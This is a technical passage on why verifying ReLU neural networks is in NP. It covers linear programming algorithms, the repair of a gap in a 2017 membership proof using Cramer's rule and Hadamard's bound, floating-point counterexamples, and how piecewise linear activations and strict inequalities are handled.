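The equations in LP(a) make its solution set flat, with no volume, so the method loosens every constraint by an amount too small to make an unsolvable system solvable. The numbers also become longer as the method runs. The denominators in the table triple after the second test, and in general the formulas for the new ellipsoid contain square roots. The method therefore rounds the numbers to a polynomial number of digits and enlarges each ellipsoid slightly to compensate.

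The ellipsoid method is slow in practice. Interior-point methods are also polynomial and much faster. In the common path-following version, which Dadush and colleagues describe, the program has the constraints Ax = b and x ≥ 0 and an objective c·x to minimise. The method works with the modified objective

c·x − μ(log x₁ + … + log x_N),

where μ is a positive number. The logarithms keep the point away from the boundary, because −log xᵢ grows without limit as xᵢ approaches 0. The method repeatedly reduces μ by some factor and corrects the point by solving a system of linear equations. As μ approaches 0, the minimiser of the modified objective approaches an optimal solution of the original program. The number of rounds again depends on bit length, since the method has to come close enough to an optimum to round to it exactly.

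LP(a) has no objective, but the checker can add a variable for the amount by which a point may break the constraints, and minimise that variable. LP(a) has a solution exactly when the minimum is 0.

### The simplex method

Many verifiers, including the solver of Katz and colleagues, build on the simplex method, which moves along the edges of the feasible region from one vertex to the next. In the early 1970s Klee and Minty constructed a distorted cube on which the original rule for choosing the next edge makes the method visit every vertex. In 310 dimensions, there are 2³¹⁰ vertices, or about 2 × 10⁹³. The simplex method is usually fast, but a checker's time limit must hold for every instance. The proof that REACH is in NP therefore needs a different algorithm for linear programming, even if practical software uses simplex.

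A better rule for choosing edges would not solve the problem. *Complexity of polytope diameters via perfect matchings* (2024) explains that a rule can be fast regardless of bit length only if a polynomially long path of edges connects any two vertices of a bounded feasible region. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is the claim that such paths always exist. OpenAI released a refutation on 24 November 2026. Kalai (2026), who had led a collaborative project on the conjecture in 2010, welcomed the result as its resolution in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

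Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, concludes that a simplex method that visits only exact vertices cannot run in polynomial time. She had not read the proof but trusted it because OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a proof checker. The practical consequences are small. By her account, the smallest region in the construction has dimension 10^(10¹⁹), a figure she got from an AI system, and real simplex software deviates from the idealised method.

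Variants of simplex can avoid this restriction. Huiberts reports that simplex methods that slightly shift the constraints run in polynomial time. *Tighter Bounds for the Randomized Polynomial-Time Simplex Algorithm for Linear Programming* (2025) discusses a randomized polynomial-time algorithm by Kelner and Spielman. A checker for NP has to be deterministic, but the certificate could include a sequence of random choices for which the algorithm succeeds.

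### Running times independent of bit length

Huiberts points out that longer numbers make each arithmetic operation in the ellipsoid method slower and also increase the number of operations. A strongly polynomial algorithm would avoid the extra operations, because its number of operations would depend only on how many numbers the linear program contains. The length of all its intermediate results would also stay polynomial in the length of the input. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the search for such an algorithm in his 1998 list of problems for the 21st century.

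In 1986 Tardos gave a partial answer, an algorithm whose number of operations depends on the constraint matrix but not on the objective or the right-hand side. In LP(a), the matrix contains the weights, and the right-hand side contains the biases and the thresholds of the specifications. If the weights are small integers and the specifications have equally small coefficients, the number of operations therefore doesn't depend on how many digits the biases and thresholds have. Vavasis and Ye obtained a similar result in 1996 with an interior-point method.

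The running time also depends on the length of the numbers, not only on the number of operations. Dadush and colleagues warn that in methods like that of Vavasis and Ye, this length can grow by a polynomial factor in every round, and so exponentially over the whole run. Ordinary rounding controls the growth, but the number of operations it needs depends on bit length. They devised a rounding procedure that avoids this dependence and used it to obtain strongly polynomial algorithms for some classes of linear programs, including those with at most two variables in each inequality.

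On 20 October 2026 they still described the general problem as open. Five weeks later, OpenAI claimed a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs, in the same batch of papers as the refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai reports that experts are planning an online seminar to study the results. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), a computer had checked the proofs by 30 November, but no human had yet verified them.

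Membership in NP does not depend on whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, because the checker's running time may grow with the bit length of the instance. The question matters more for networks with real weights. Dadush and colleagues note that a strongly polynomial algorithm also runs in polynomial time on an idealised machine that adds, multiplies, divides and compares real numbers in single steps. With such an algorithm, the checker could also handle real weights on that machine.

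### Rational weights, binary digits and exact arithmetic

The proof has a gap on an ordinary computer if weights can be arbitrary real numbers. Sälzer and Lange's 2021 paper allows such weights in networks but not in ReLU-linear programs, so its translation from networks to programs fails for a weight such as √2. Their 2022 version uses rational weights, which closes this gap and also helps to bound the length of a violating input.

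If a network has even one irrational weight, it can be that only irrational inputs violate the specification. Suppose a network computes y = √2 · x and the output y = 2 is forbidden. The only violation is x = √2. If the certificate is an activation pattern, it doesn't have to include this input, but the checker still has to compute with the irrational weight.

Finite notations such as "√2" do not solve the problem in general. Consider a node whose weights are square roots of integers and whose inputs are all fixed at 1. Deciding whether its output reaches a given threshold means comparing a sum of square roots with that threshold. The two may agree to more digits than a calculator can display, and for decades nobody could prove that even this comparison is in NP.

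The bounds also assume that the instance gives its numbers in binary. Binary is more demanding than unary because it makes the instance shorter, and the checker must run in time polynomial in the instance's length. The same checker would therefore still be polynomial if the instance represented 1,000,000 by a million strokes. Weights in the usual 32-bit floating-point format also cause no difficulty, because their denominators are powers of two no larger than 2¹⁴⁹ and each weight takes fewer than 200 bits as a fraction.

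The checker has to calculate exactly or control its rounding errors, as the ellipsoid method does. Commercial linear programming software typically uses floating-point numbers and accepts a point that violates a constraint by up to about 10⁻⁶. The largest output of the three-node network is 1/2, at the input (1, 1), so the network is safe if only outputs of at least 1/2 + 10⁻⁹ are forbidden. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the software could return (1, 1) as a solution for the pattern 1 1 1, and the checker would accept a certificate for a no-instance.

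## Using an input as the certificate: the 2017 proof, its gap and the repair

In their 2017 proof of membership in NP, Katz and colleagues use the obvious certificate, an input on which the network misbehaves. The checker runs the network on this input and tests the linear constraints, but the proof, only a few lines in their appendix, sets no limit on the input's length. The rest of their NP-completeness proof concerns hardness, where Sälzer and Lange found a separate error.

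### The missing bound

Sälzer and Lange raised this objection in 2021. They accept that the checker runs in time polynomial in the combined length of the instance and the input. But if the shortest violation of a 1,000-bit instance had 2¹⁰⁰⁰ digits, the checker could be fast for the length of its certificate but far too slow for the length of the instance.

Irrational inputs cause a worse problem. In 2022 Sälzer and Lange added that the argument doesn't even show that REACH is recursively enumerable, meaning that some program eventually confirms every yes-instance, though it may run forever on no-instances. The natural program for REACH would run the network on each rational input in turn. If a network's violations all occurred at irrational inputs, the program would never find one, and the 2017 proof doesn't rule out such networks.

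The objection is to the proof, and Sälzer and Lange see no reason to doubt the theorem itself. Another part of the same appendix contains most of what the proof is missing. To show that their method can always reach an answer, Katz and colleagues split every ReLU node into its on and off cases and run the simplex method on each combination. They observe that each combination is a pure simplex problem whose solutions all satisfy the ReLU constraints. These problems are the programs LP(a) in a different notation. The procedure decides REACH in finite time, but the membership proof doesn't use it, and neither part of the appendix limits the number of digits in a solution.

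An extended version of the paper by Katz and colleagues appeared in the journal *Formal Methods in System Design* in February 2022. Sälzer and Lange correctly report in a footnote that the gap is still there. The journal version changes the hardness proof but repeats the membership argument word for word.

### Squaring in place of ReLU

We can test whether the missing bound is just a formality by replacing ReLU with another activation function and seeing whether the argument still works. Its wording doesn't depend on what a ReLU node computes, so if the argument were complete, it would also apply to nodes that output z².

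For such nodes, the argument fails in three ways. In the simplest case, the network computes y = x² and the forbidden output is y = 2. The only inputs that violate the property are √2 and −√2, so no rational certificate exists.

In other networks, a rational violation exists but is too long to write down. Take a network with inputs x₁, …, xₖ and outputs

yᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ² for i = 1, …, k − 1.

The input specification requires x₁ = 2, and the output specification requires every yᵢ to be 0. The only violation then has inputs 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before. With 31 inputs, the last is 2 to the power 2³⁰, which has more than a billion binary digits.

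Even a short certificate can be too expensive to check. A chain of k squaring nodes turns the input 2 into 2^(2ᵏ):

| Squaring nodes in the chain | Output for the input 2 | Binary digits of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 |
| 3 | 256 | 9 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 33 |
| 10 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,025 |
| 30 | 2 to the power 2³⁰ | 1,073,741,825 |

A checker that runs the network exactly therefore needs exponential time just to write down the result.

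The 2017 wording would still place REACH for squaring networks in NP, a result with no known proof. A complete proof for ReLU networks therefore has to use a property that squaring lacks, namely linearity once the activation pattern is fixed.

### The repair

Sälzer and Lange closed the gap in 2022 as a corollary of their own membership proof. If an instance has a violation, possibly an irrational one, with activation pattern a, then the linear program LP(a) has a solution. A standard theorem, which they take from a textbook by Korte and Vygen, states that a linear program with rational coefficients and an optimal solution also has an optimal solution of polynomial bit length. The theorem applies to LP(a) because its coefficients are rational and, since it has no objective, all its solutions count as optimal. LP(a) therefore has a solution of polynomial bit length, and by the correctness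 proof for LP(a), the input variables of that solution form a violation.

The certificate in the repaired proof is still just an input. The proof uses the activation pattern only to show that a short input exists, and the checker does not receive it. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange thought a bound might come from the precision needed to approximate real inputs. The 2022 argument instead replaces the original violation with another one, which may be far from it.

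The theorem has a short proof. We move from an arbitrary solution to a vertex, write the vertex as the solution of a system of equations, and bound the fractions in that solution.

### Moving to a vertex

Consider a linear program with d variables. Multiplying each constraint by its denominators makes all coefficients and constants integers, and we assume their absolute values are at most 2ᵇ. A constraint is tight at a point if its two sides are equal there, so an equation is tight at every solution and an inequality only on its boundary.

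We start at any solution. If the tight constraints do not determine the point, they all remain tight along some line through it. We follow this line until another constraint becomes tight. The new constraint is independent of the others, because its left side changes along the line and theirs do not. After at most d moves, there are d independent tight constraints, so the point is a vertex. Lecture notes from the University of Washington shorten the argument by starting with a set of tight constraints that is as large as possible.

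The three-node network has an irrational violation at (1, √3/2), where the activation pattern is 1 1 1. Inside the unit square, the linear program for this pattern reduces to x₁ ≥ x₂ and 4x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 7. The only tight constraint at (1, √3/2) is x₁ ≤ 1, so the point can move up or down along the right edge of the square. If it moves down, x₂ falls from about 0.87 to 3/4, where 4x₁ + 4x₂ = 7, and the point reaches the vertex (1, 3/4), the violation from the earlier example. If it moves up, it stops at (1, 1), another rational violation.

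### Cramer's rule

The tight constraints at a vertex form a system of equations Mx = r, where M is a d × d matrix of integers, r is a vector of integers, and x is the only solution. Cramer's rule gives each coordinate as a fraction:

xⱼ = det(Mⱼ) / det(M),

where Mⱼ is the matrix M with r in place of column j.

Räcke's *Seidels LP-algorithm* proves the rule as follows. Let Xⱼ be the identity matrix with column j replaced by x. Its determinant is xⱼ. The product M Xⱼ has the same columns as M except column j, which is Mx = r, so M Xⱼ = Mⱼ. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so det(M) · xⱼ = det(Mⱼ), and dividing by det(M) gives the rule.

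For the vertex (1, 3/4), the equations are x₁ = 1 and 4x₁ + 4x₂ = 7. The matrix M has rows (1, 0) and (4, 4), so det(M) = 4. Putting the constants 1 and 7 in the first column gives the determinant 1 · 4 − 0 · 7 = 4, and putting them in the second gives 1 · 7 − 1 · 4 = 3. Dividing each by det(M) gives the coordinates 4/4 and 3/4.

The determinant of an integer matrix is a sum of products of integers, so it is an integer. Every vertex is therefore rational, and all its coordinates can share the denominator det(M), which a certificate needs to contain only once.

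### Hadamard's bound

The last step is to show that the determinants are not too large. Up to its sign, a determinant is the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the columns of the matrix. Among all boxes with given edge lengths, the one with perpendicular edges has the greatest volume. This is Hadamard's inequality, and it means that a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its columns. A column with d entries of at most 2ᵇ has length at most √d · 2ᵇ, so every numerator and denominator is at most

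(√d · 2ᵇ)ᵈ.

This bound is about d(b + ½ log₂ d) bits long. For d = 5 and b = 10, it is just under 2⁵⁶, so each coordinate is a ratio of two integers of at most 56 bits each.

A cruder bound also works. Notes from Columbia University expand the determinant into d! products of d entries, which gives d! · 2ᵇᵈ. For the same d and b this is just under 2⁵⁷, one bit more. The difference is larger for 310 variables, where the factor d! contributes 2,124 bits and Hadamard's factor contributes 1,283, but the number of bits is polynomial under both bounds.

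LP(a) has at most L variables, where L is the instance length, and its scaled coefficients have at most about L bits. Each coordinate of a vertex therefore has at most about L² bits, up to a logarithmic term. This completes the repair for regions that have a vertex.

The ellipsoid method depends on the same calculation. *Polynomiality of Linear Programming* uses Cramer's rule and Hadamard's inequality to find a ball that contains every vertex, and the method uses this ball as its first ellipsoid. A proof that avoids bounding the violating input therefore still relies on such a bound inside the linear programming algorithm.

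### Regions without a vertex

Moving to a vertex can fail if the feasible region contains a whole line, because the point may then move forever without meeting a new constraint. This happens only if the input specification leaves some inputs unbounded. For example, suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), all inputs are allowed, and outputs of at least 1 are forbidden. The violating inputs form the half-plane x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1, which has an edge but no vertices.

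The remedy is to write each variable as a difference xᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ with xᵢ⁺ ≥ 0 and xᵢ⁻ ≥ 0. A region in which no variable can be negative contains no whole line, since along any line at least one variable eventually becomes negative in one direction. If the region has a solution, it therefore has a vertex. In the example, the constraint becomes

x₁⁺ − x₁⁻ − x₂⁺ + x₂⁻ ≥ 1.

One vertex has x₁⁺ = 1 and all other variables equal to 0. It corresponds to the input (1, 0), whose output is 1.

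Lecture notes from MIT explain where the new vertices come from. If a program requires only y ≥ 1 and leaves x free, its region has no vertex. After the substitution for x, the point with x⁺ = x⁻ = 0 and y = 1 is a vertex, because x⁺ ≥ 0 and x⁻ ≥ 0 are both tight there. The substitution in effect adds vertices where some of the original variables are 0.

The program now has 2d variables, but the exponent in the bound is still d, because xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ cannot both be positive at a vertex. If they were, raising or lowering both by the same small amount would not affect any tight constraint, so the point would not be a vertex. At least one variable in each pair is therefore 0, and at most d variables are nonzero. These solve a system of at most d equations whose coefficients are the old ones, apart from some signs, so the bound (√d · 2ᵇ)ᵈ still holds. In terms of the original variables, a solvable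 program has a solution determined by d independent equations, each of which either makes a constraint tight or sets a variable to 0.

### Running the network on a fraction

A short certificate is useful only if the checker can run the network on it in polynomial time. The checker must also reject false certificates in polynomial time, and these need not be vertices, so the network has to be easy to evaluate on every short rational input.

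Let q be a common denominator of the input coordinates, and suppose for now that the weights and biases are integers below 2ᵇ in absolute value. Every node value is then an integer divided by q. In a network of width w, the numerator at a node is the sum of at most w products, each a weight times a numerator from the previous layer, plus the bias times q. If the bound on the bit length of the previous layer's numerators also covers q, the new numerator exceeds that bound by at most b + log₂(w + 1) bits. ReLU either keeps the numerator or replaces it with 0, and the denominator stays q.

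If the weights are fractions, the common denominator also includes the denominators of each layer's weights and biases. As in the matrix products, these denominators add at most about as many bits as the instance contains.

Consider a network with the same shape as ACAS Xu, but with integer weights, biases and thresholds below 2⁸. LP(a) has 310 variables, and Hadamard's bound limits each numerator and denominator of a vertex to 3,763 bits. Eliminating the hidden nodes by substitution leaves 5 variables, with coefficients and constants below 2⁹². The vertices are still the same inputs, but the bound falls to 466 bits. Running the network on such an input adds at most 93 bits to the numerators. The checker therefore handles integers of at most 559 bits until it tests the specifications, which takes only a few more multiplications and comparisons.

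### Three certificates

REACH therefore has at least two valid certificates, the activation pattern and the violating input. The proof about vertices suggests another one in between, a pattern together with a list of the constraints that are tight at some vertex. For the network with integer weights, the three compare as follows:

| Certificate | Length | Work for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | 300 bits | Solve a linear program |
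| Pattern and tight constraints | 345 bits | Solve 5 linear equations and test the solution |
| Violating input | At most 2,801 bits | Run the network |

The tight constraints take 45 bits because five of them determine the input, and identifying each one among the substituted program's 311 constraints takes 9 bits. The last row is a worst case that allows 466 bits for each of five numerators and for their common denominator, plus five sign bits. A typical violation is much shorter. For example, an input of five ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 160 bits.

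Given the tight constraints, the checker finds the vertex by Gaussian elimination, the usual method of removing one variable at a time. It then tests whether the vertex satisfies the other constraints of LP(a). With suitable cancelling, the elimination takes polynomial time. According to the MIT notes, this is not obvious, because the method performs many multiplications in succession and each could double the length of a number, as in a chain of squarings. The numbers stay short because every intermediate value is again a ratio of determinants of parts of the matrix, and these are short by Hadamard's bound.

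Neither this checker nor the one that runs the network on an input needs an algorithm for linear programming. The proof that REACH is in NP therefore does not depend on Khachiyan's 1979 result, although the version that uses only the activation pattern does. Similarly, according to Goemans (1994), in *Linear Programming*, researchers had observed since the early 1970s that linear programming is in both NP and coNP, before they had a polynomial-time algorithm for it. A short solution is enough to show that it is in NP.

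The activation pattern is not always the shortest of the three certificates. In a network with two inputs and a million ReLU nodes, the violating input may well be shorter. But the proof for activation patterns is simpler, because it doesn't use vertices or determinants except inside the linear programming algorithm. The proof for inputs needs both, as well as the patterns.

### Counterexamples in practice

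Verifiers almost always report a violation as an input that causes it, commonly called a counterexample. The user can check the violation by running the network on that input, without trusting the verifier or understanding how it works. Isac, Barrett and colleagues, who developed a way for verifiers to produce proofs, write that an input that triggers an error is easy to confirm, but a claim that no error exists could result from a flaw in the verifier.

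VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, follows the same practice. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it and compare the result with the specification. They allow for small numerical deviations because both the tools and the network use floating-point numbers. Katz and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic among the implementation details crucial to their solver's performance.

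Rounding can change the verdict on a counterexample. Consider the network

y = −ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 3x),

which computes −|3x − 1|, and let all outputs y ≥ 0 be forbidden. The only violation is x = 1/3. As a fraction this is a very short certificate, but no binary floating-point number is equal to 1/3. The nearest one in 32-bit format is 11,184,811/2²⁵. At this input, 3x − 1 is exactly 2⁻²⁵, so the true output is −2⁻²⁵, or about −3 × 10⁻⁸, which is permitted.

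A processor that rounds after every operation rounds 3x to 1 and computes the output 0 instead, which is forbidden. Many processors can also multiply and add in one step and round only at the end, which gives −2⁻²⁵ again. The same counterexample can therefore pass on one machine and fail on another.

A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ removes the disagreement, because this input then counts as a violation on both machines. But the judge may then accept a counterexample for a safe network, as with linear programming software. This would happen here if the property forbade only outputs of at least 10⁻⁷.

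The vertices in the proof are sensitive to rounding because they lie exactly on the boundary of several constraints. If the region has an interior, a point inside it is a better choice. For the pattern 1 1 1 in the three-node network, the region has the corners (1, 3/4), (1, 1) and (7/8, 7/8), whose average is (23/24, 7/8). The output there is 1/3, above the threshold of 1/4. Rounding this point to (0.96, 0.88) gives an output of 0.34, which is still a violation. In d dimensions, the average of d + 1 vertices that do not all lie in one hyperplane is an interior point, and its bit length is still polynomial.

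A checker can also avoid tolerances by computing exactly. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so the checker can run the network on a reported counterexample without rounding. This settles whether the input violates the property when the network is computed in real-number arithmetic. The software on an aircraft or in a car rounds as it computes, so it may behave differently on the same input.

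A counterexample that narrowly fails the exact test may still have a useful activation pattern. At 11,184,811/2²⁵, the first ReLU node of the example is on and the second is off. The linear program for the pattern 1 0 requires 3x − 1 ≥ 0 and −(3x − 1) ≥ 0, and its only solution is x = 1/3. The pattern is therefore a valid certificate and leads to the true violation, even though the reported input was wrong. This is not guaranteed, because a near miss can lie in a neighbouring region that contains no violation. With the threshold at 10⁻⁷, the linear programs for all four patterns have no solution, so an exact checker rejects every certificate.

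## Other piecewise linear activations and strict inequalities

The construction of LP(a) also works when a node has more than two cases. In 2022 Sälzer and Lange extended their proof to all piecewise linear activations, functions made of finitely many linear pieces that meet at breakpoints. ReLU has two pieces and one breakpoint, at 0. For a general activation, the certificate specifies which piece each node's weighted sum z falls in.

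### Choosing a piece

A function with k pieces needs ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits to number them. Suppose the certificate assigns a node to the piece between the breakpoints t and t′, where the function is αz + β. The checker then adds the constraints

t ≤ z ≤ t′ and h = αz + β.

The first and last pieces extend to infinity, so each needs only one of the two inequalities.

Two common examples are leaky ReLU and hard tanh. Leaky ReLU outputs a small multiple of z, such as z/100, where ReLU outputs 0. Hard tanh outputs z but cuts it off at −1 and 1:

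| Activation | Piece | Constraints | Bits per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | Lower | z ≤ 0 and h = z/100 | 1 |
| | Upper | z ≥ 0 and h = z | |
| Hard tanh | Lower | z ≤ −1 and h = −1 | 2 |
| | Middle | −1 ≤ z ≤ 1 and h = z | |
| | Upper | z ≥ 1 and h = 1 | |

Hard tanh is a cheap substitute for the smooth function tanh, which has no linear pieces to choose from and needs a different treatment.

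Hard tanh has three pieces, so a two-bit encoding leaves one code unused, and the checker rejects that code. Numbering the patterns of the whole network takes fewer bits. A network with 300 hard tanh nodes has 3³⁰⁰ patterns, so the number of a pattern takes 476 bits instead of 600. Either way the certificate is short, because an instance that lists the k pieces of an activation has more than k bits, while the number of a piece has only about log₂ k.

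The correctness proof works as before, with the formula for the chosen piece in place of the two ReLU cases.

For continuous activations, we could also have derived the result from the theorem for ReLU networks. If the pieces have slopes α₁, …, αₖ and meet at t₁ < … < tₖ₋₁, and the first piece is α₁z + β₁, then

f(z) = α₁z + β₁ + (α₂ − α₁) ReLU(z − t₁) + … + (αₖ − αₖ₋₁) ReLU(z − tₖ₋₁).

Each ReLU term changes the slope at one breakpoint. Hard tanh, for example, is −1 + ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1). Translating a function with k pieces into ReLUs takes k − 1 bits per node, most of which are redundant, because a number above one breakpoint is also above all the smaller ones. For a function with 256 pieces, the translation needs 255 bits, while a certificate that identifies the piece directly needs 8.

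### Max pooling

Networks that process images often contain max pooling nodes, which output the largest of several values v₁, …, vₚ from the previous layer, typically the four values in a 2 × 2 window. Sälzer and Lange include pooling layers among those with piecewise linear activations, but their formal definition covers only functions of a single number, so max pooling needs its own constraints.

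Here the certificate gives the index i of the largest entry, and the checker adds

h = vᵢ and vᵢ ≥ vⱼ for every other j.

This takes ⌈log₂ p⌉ bits, one equation and p − 1 inequalities. If the entries at some violation are 2, 5, 5 and 1, indices 2 and 3 both fit, and either gives h = 5.

ReLU nodes can also compute a maximum, because max(v₁, v₂) = v₂ + ReLU(v₁ − v₂). Applying this three times gives the maximum of four entries, but uses 3 bits instead of the 2 needed to identify the largest entry directly. For a 3 × 3 window, it uses 8 bits instead of 4. The other usual parts of an image network, convolutional layers and average pooling, add no bits of their own because they compute weighted sums.

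The same method works for any piecewise linear function of several variables if polynomially many linear inequalities describe the region of each piece.

### Where closed constraints fail

The constraints t ≤ z ≤ t′ include both endpoints, so neighbouring pieces share a breakpoint. If the activation is continuous, both formulas give the same output there, so the overlap is harmless, like a tie at a ReLU node. Ties in max pooling are also harmless, because choosing any of the tied entries gives the same output.

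Binarized networks, which store weights and node outputs in single bits, use the sign function. Unlike ReLU and max, the sign function is discontinuous, but *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification* (2022) lists all three as piecewise linear. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) defines sign(z) as −1 if z < 0 and 1 if z ≥ 0.

Suppose a network computes y = sign(x), with sign(0) = 1, the allowed inputs are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the output −1 is forbidden. The network is safe because its output is always 1. But the closed constraints for the lower piece, x ≤ 0 and y = −1, have the solution x = 0, so the checker would accept a certificate for a no-instance. The checker has to use the strict inequality x < 0.

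The activation's definition determines which piece needs the strict inequality. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) uses a linear threshold function that is 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise. Its breakpoint belongs to the lower piece, so the upper piece needs the strict inequality. If the sign function is defined to be 0 at z = 0, that point is its own piece, with the constraint z = 0, and both neighbouring pieces need strict inequalities.

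We can't avoid the problem by replacing a jump with ReLU nodes, because ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, as Bournez and colleagues point out. But nodes that jump between constants are in one way easier to handle than ReLU nodes, because their outputs are known numbers once the certificate fixes their pieces. In a network whose hidden nodes are all threshold nodes, the pattern therefore determines every value after the first hidden layer, and only the conditions on the first layer still restrict the input.

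Strict inequalities can also come from the specification, even if every node is a ReLU node. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) uses essentially the same certificate to show that several verification problems are in coNP. His output conditions for robustness require every other class to score at most as much as the correct one, so a tie is allowed and a violation needs a strictly larger score. In general, if a property requires c·y ≤ d for all allowed inputs, a violation is an allowed input whose output y satisfies c·y > d.

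The largest output of the three-node network from earlier is 1/2, at the input (1, 1). If the property forbids only outputs above 1/2, the network is safe, but a checker that tests y ≥ 1/2 finds (1, 1) and wrongly reports a violation. Testing y ≥ 1/2 + 10⁻⁹ would avoid this error, but a fixed margin misses violations in networks whose largest output exceeds the threshold by less than the margin.

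Wurm's certificate assigns each node a closed interval on which the activation has a linear formula. This works for continuous activations but not for the lower piece of the sign function, which doesn't include its endpoint. His linear program has one strict inequality, for the violated output condition.

### A separate slack for each node

Sälzer and Lange allow jumps, and their definition assigns every breakpoint to the piece on its right. A node assigned to the piece from t to t′ must therefore satisfy z < t′. To express this in a linear program, they give each node a slack variable, here called e₁, e₂ and so on, and write

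z ≤ t′ + eᵢ.

If the slack eᵢ is negative, the strict inequality holds. The checker minimises the vector of all slacks and accepts if every slack in the optimal solution is negative.

A vector of slacks need not have a single minimum, because lowering one slack may raise another. The proof does not specify how to weigh one slack against another. A linear program minimises one linear expression, and the obvious choice is the sum of the slacks. A direct calculation, not taken from a published correction, shows that this choice can fail.

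Let step(z) be 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input u, where 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, and

h₁ = step(−3u), h₂ = step(u − 1), y = h₁ + h₂.

The output 0 is forbidden. It occurs when both step nodes output 0, which requires −3u < 0 and u − 1 < 0. Every u strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore a violation, and the only pattern that fits is 0 0. The slack constraints for this pattern are

e₁ ≥ −3u and e₂ ≥ −(1 − u).

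For each input, the smallest possible slacks are as follows:

| u | e₁ | e₂ | Sum | Both negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | No |
| 1/4 | −3/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | Yes |
| 1/2 | −3/2 | −1/2 | −2 | Yes |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | No |

The sum is −1 − 2u, which is smallest at u = 1. The checker rejects the pattern because e₂ = 0 at that point, even though both slacks are negative at u = 1/2. It also rejects every other pattern, because the output under those patterns is at least 1, so this yes-instance has no accepted certificate.

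Other readings of "minimise" don't help. Minimising e₁ first and then e₂ also gives u = 1. If a solution counts as optimal when no slack can be reduced without increasing another, then every u from 0 to 1 gives an optimal solution, so the checker might still pick u = 1.

A minimum may also not exist. Suppose a network computes y = step(x), all inputs are allowed, and the output 0 is forbidden. Then the only slack constraint is e₁ ≥ x. Since x can be any negative number, e₁ has no lower bound.

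These problems affect the proof for activations that jump, not the theorem for ReLU networks, which needs no slacks.

### One shared slack

The repair is to use the same slack e for all strict inequalities. The checker replaces each condition z < t with

z ≤ t + e,

adds the constraint e ≥ −1, and minimises e. It accepts if the linear program has a solution and the minimum is negative.

In the example, the constraints become e ≥ −3u and e ≥ −(1 − u). The first bound falls as u grows and the second rises, so e is smallest where they meet, at u = 1/4. The minimum is e = −3/4, and the checker accepts.

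The original conditions can be satisfied exactly when the minimum value of e is negative. Suppose some point satisfies them. Each strict inequality z < t then holds with a positive margin t − z. Let g be the smallest of these finitely many margins, or 1 if they are all larger than 1. The same point with e = −g satisfies the new linear program, so the minimum is negative. Conversely, if the minimum is negative, then z ≤ t + e < t for every strict condition, so the solution satisfies the original constraints. The bound e ≥ −1 keeps e from decreasing without limit, and any other negative rational bound would also work.

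Strict lower bounds and strict specifications work the same way once their signs are reversed; for example, y > 1/4 becomes −y ≤ −1/4 + e. In the three-node network with pattern 1 1 1, the maximum output is 1/2, so the minimum e is −1/4 and the checker accepts. If the forbidden condition is y > 1/2 instead, the minimum e is 0 and the checker rejects.

The shared slack adds one variable and one constraint, so the linear program still has polynomial size. A violating input can also still serve as the certificate. The new program has an optimal solution, so it has one of polynomial bit length, and the input in that solution is a violation. The earlier argument about vertices would not be enough here. In the step network, neither vertex of the closed region 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 is a violation, but the program with the shared slack gives u = 1/4.

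*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to turn specifications with strict inequalities into reachability questions. It rewrites y < 0 as y + ε ≤ 0 with ε > 0. A single ε between 0 and 1 is enough for all such conditions, because one can take the smallest. The construction makes ε an additional input of the network. The only strict condition left is ε > 0, which a linear program can check for a given activation pattern by maximising ε. This is the same calculation as minimising e, with ε = −e.

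### Solving several linear programs instead

Wurm instead cites a result of Jonsson and Bäckström that systems of strict and non-strict linear inequalities are solvable in polynomial time. The conference version of their work, *A Linear-Programming Approach to Temporal Reasoning*, splits a strict inequality z < t into z ≤ t and z ≠ t. For each condition z ≠ t, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values of z that the other constraints allow. The condition is impossible only if there is no solution or both values equal t.

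This tests each condition z ≠ t on its own, but a violation has to satisfy all of them together. Jonsson and Backstrom use convexity to show that the separate tests are enough. Each equation z = t describes a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension less than the space around it. They prove that if finitely many hyperplanes cover a convex set, then one of them contains the whole set. So if each condition can be satisfied on its own, the hyperplanes cannot cover all solutions, and some solution satisfies every condition.

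Averaging handles strict inequalities even more simply. If each strict inequality has a solution that satisfies it strictly and all the others with ≤, the average of these solutions satisfies all the strict inequalities. In the step network, u = 1 satisfies −3u < 0 and u = 0 satisfies u − 1 < 0. Their average, u = 1/2, satisfies both.

The checker can also minimise each slack in its own linear program, with every slack constrained to lie between −1 and 0. It accepts if all the minima are negative, because averaging the solutions then gives a point where every slack is negative. If slacks could be positive, the test could accept contradictory conditions such as x < 0 and −x < 0, since each is satisfiable alone.

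All these methods take polynomial time. For 300 strict inequalities, Jonsson and Backstrom's method needs up to 600 linear programs, using a separate slack for each inequality needs 300, and using one shared slack needs only one.

### Irrational breakpoints

Sälzer and Lange require the slopes and constants of the pieces to be rational, but their definition lets breakpoints be any real numbers. For continuous activations this makes no difference. If the pieces αz + β and α′z + β′ have different slopes and meet at t, then αt + β = α′t + β′, so

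t = (β′ − β)/(α − α′),

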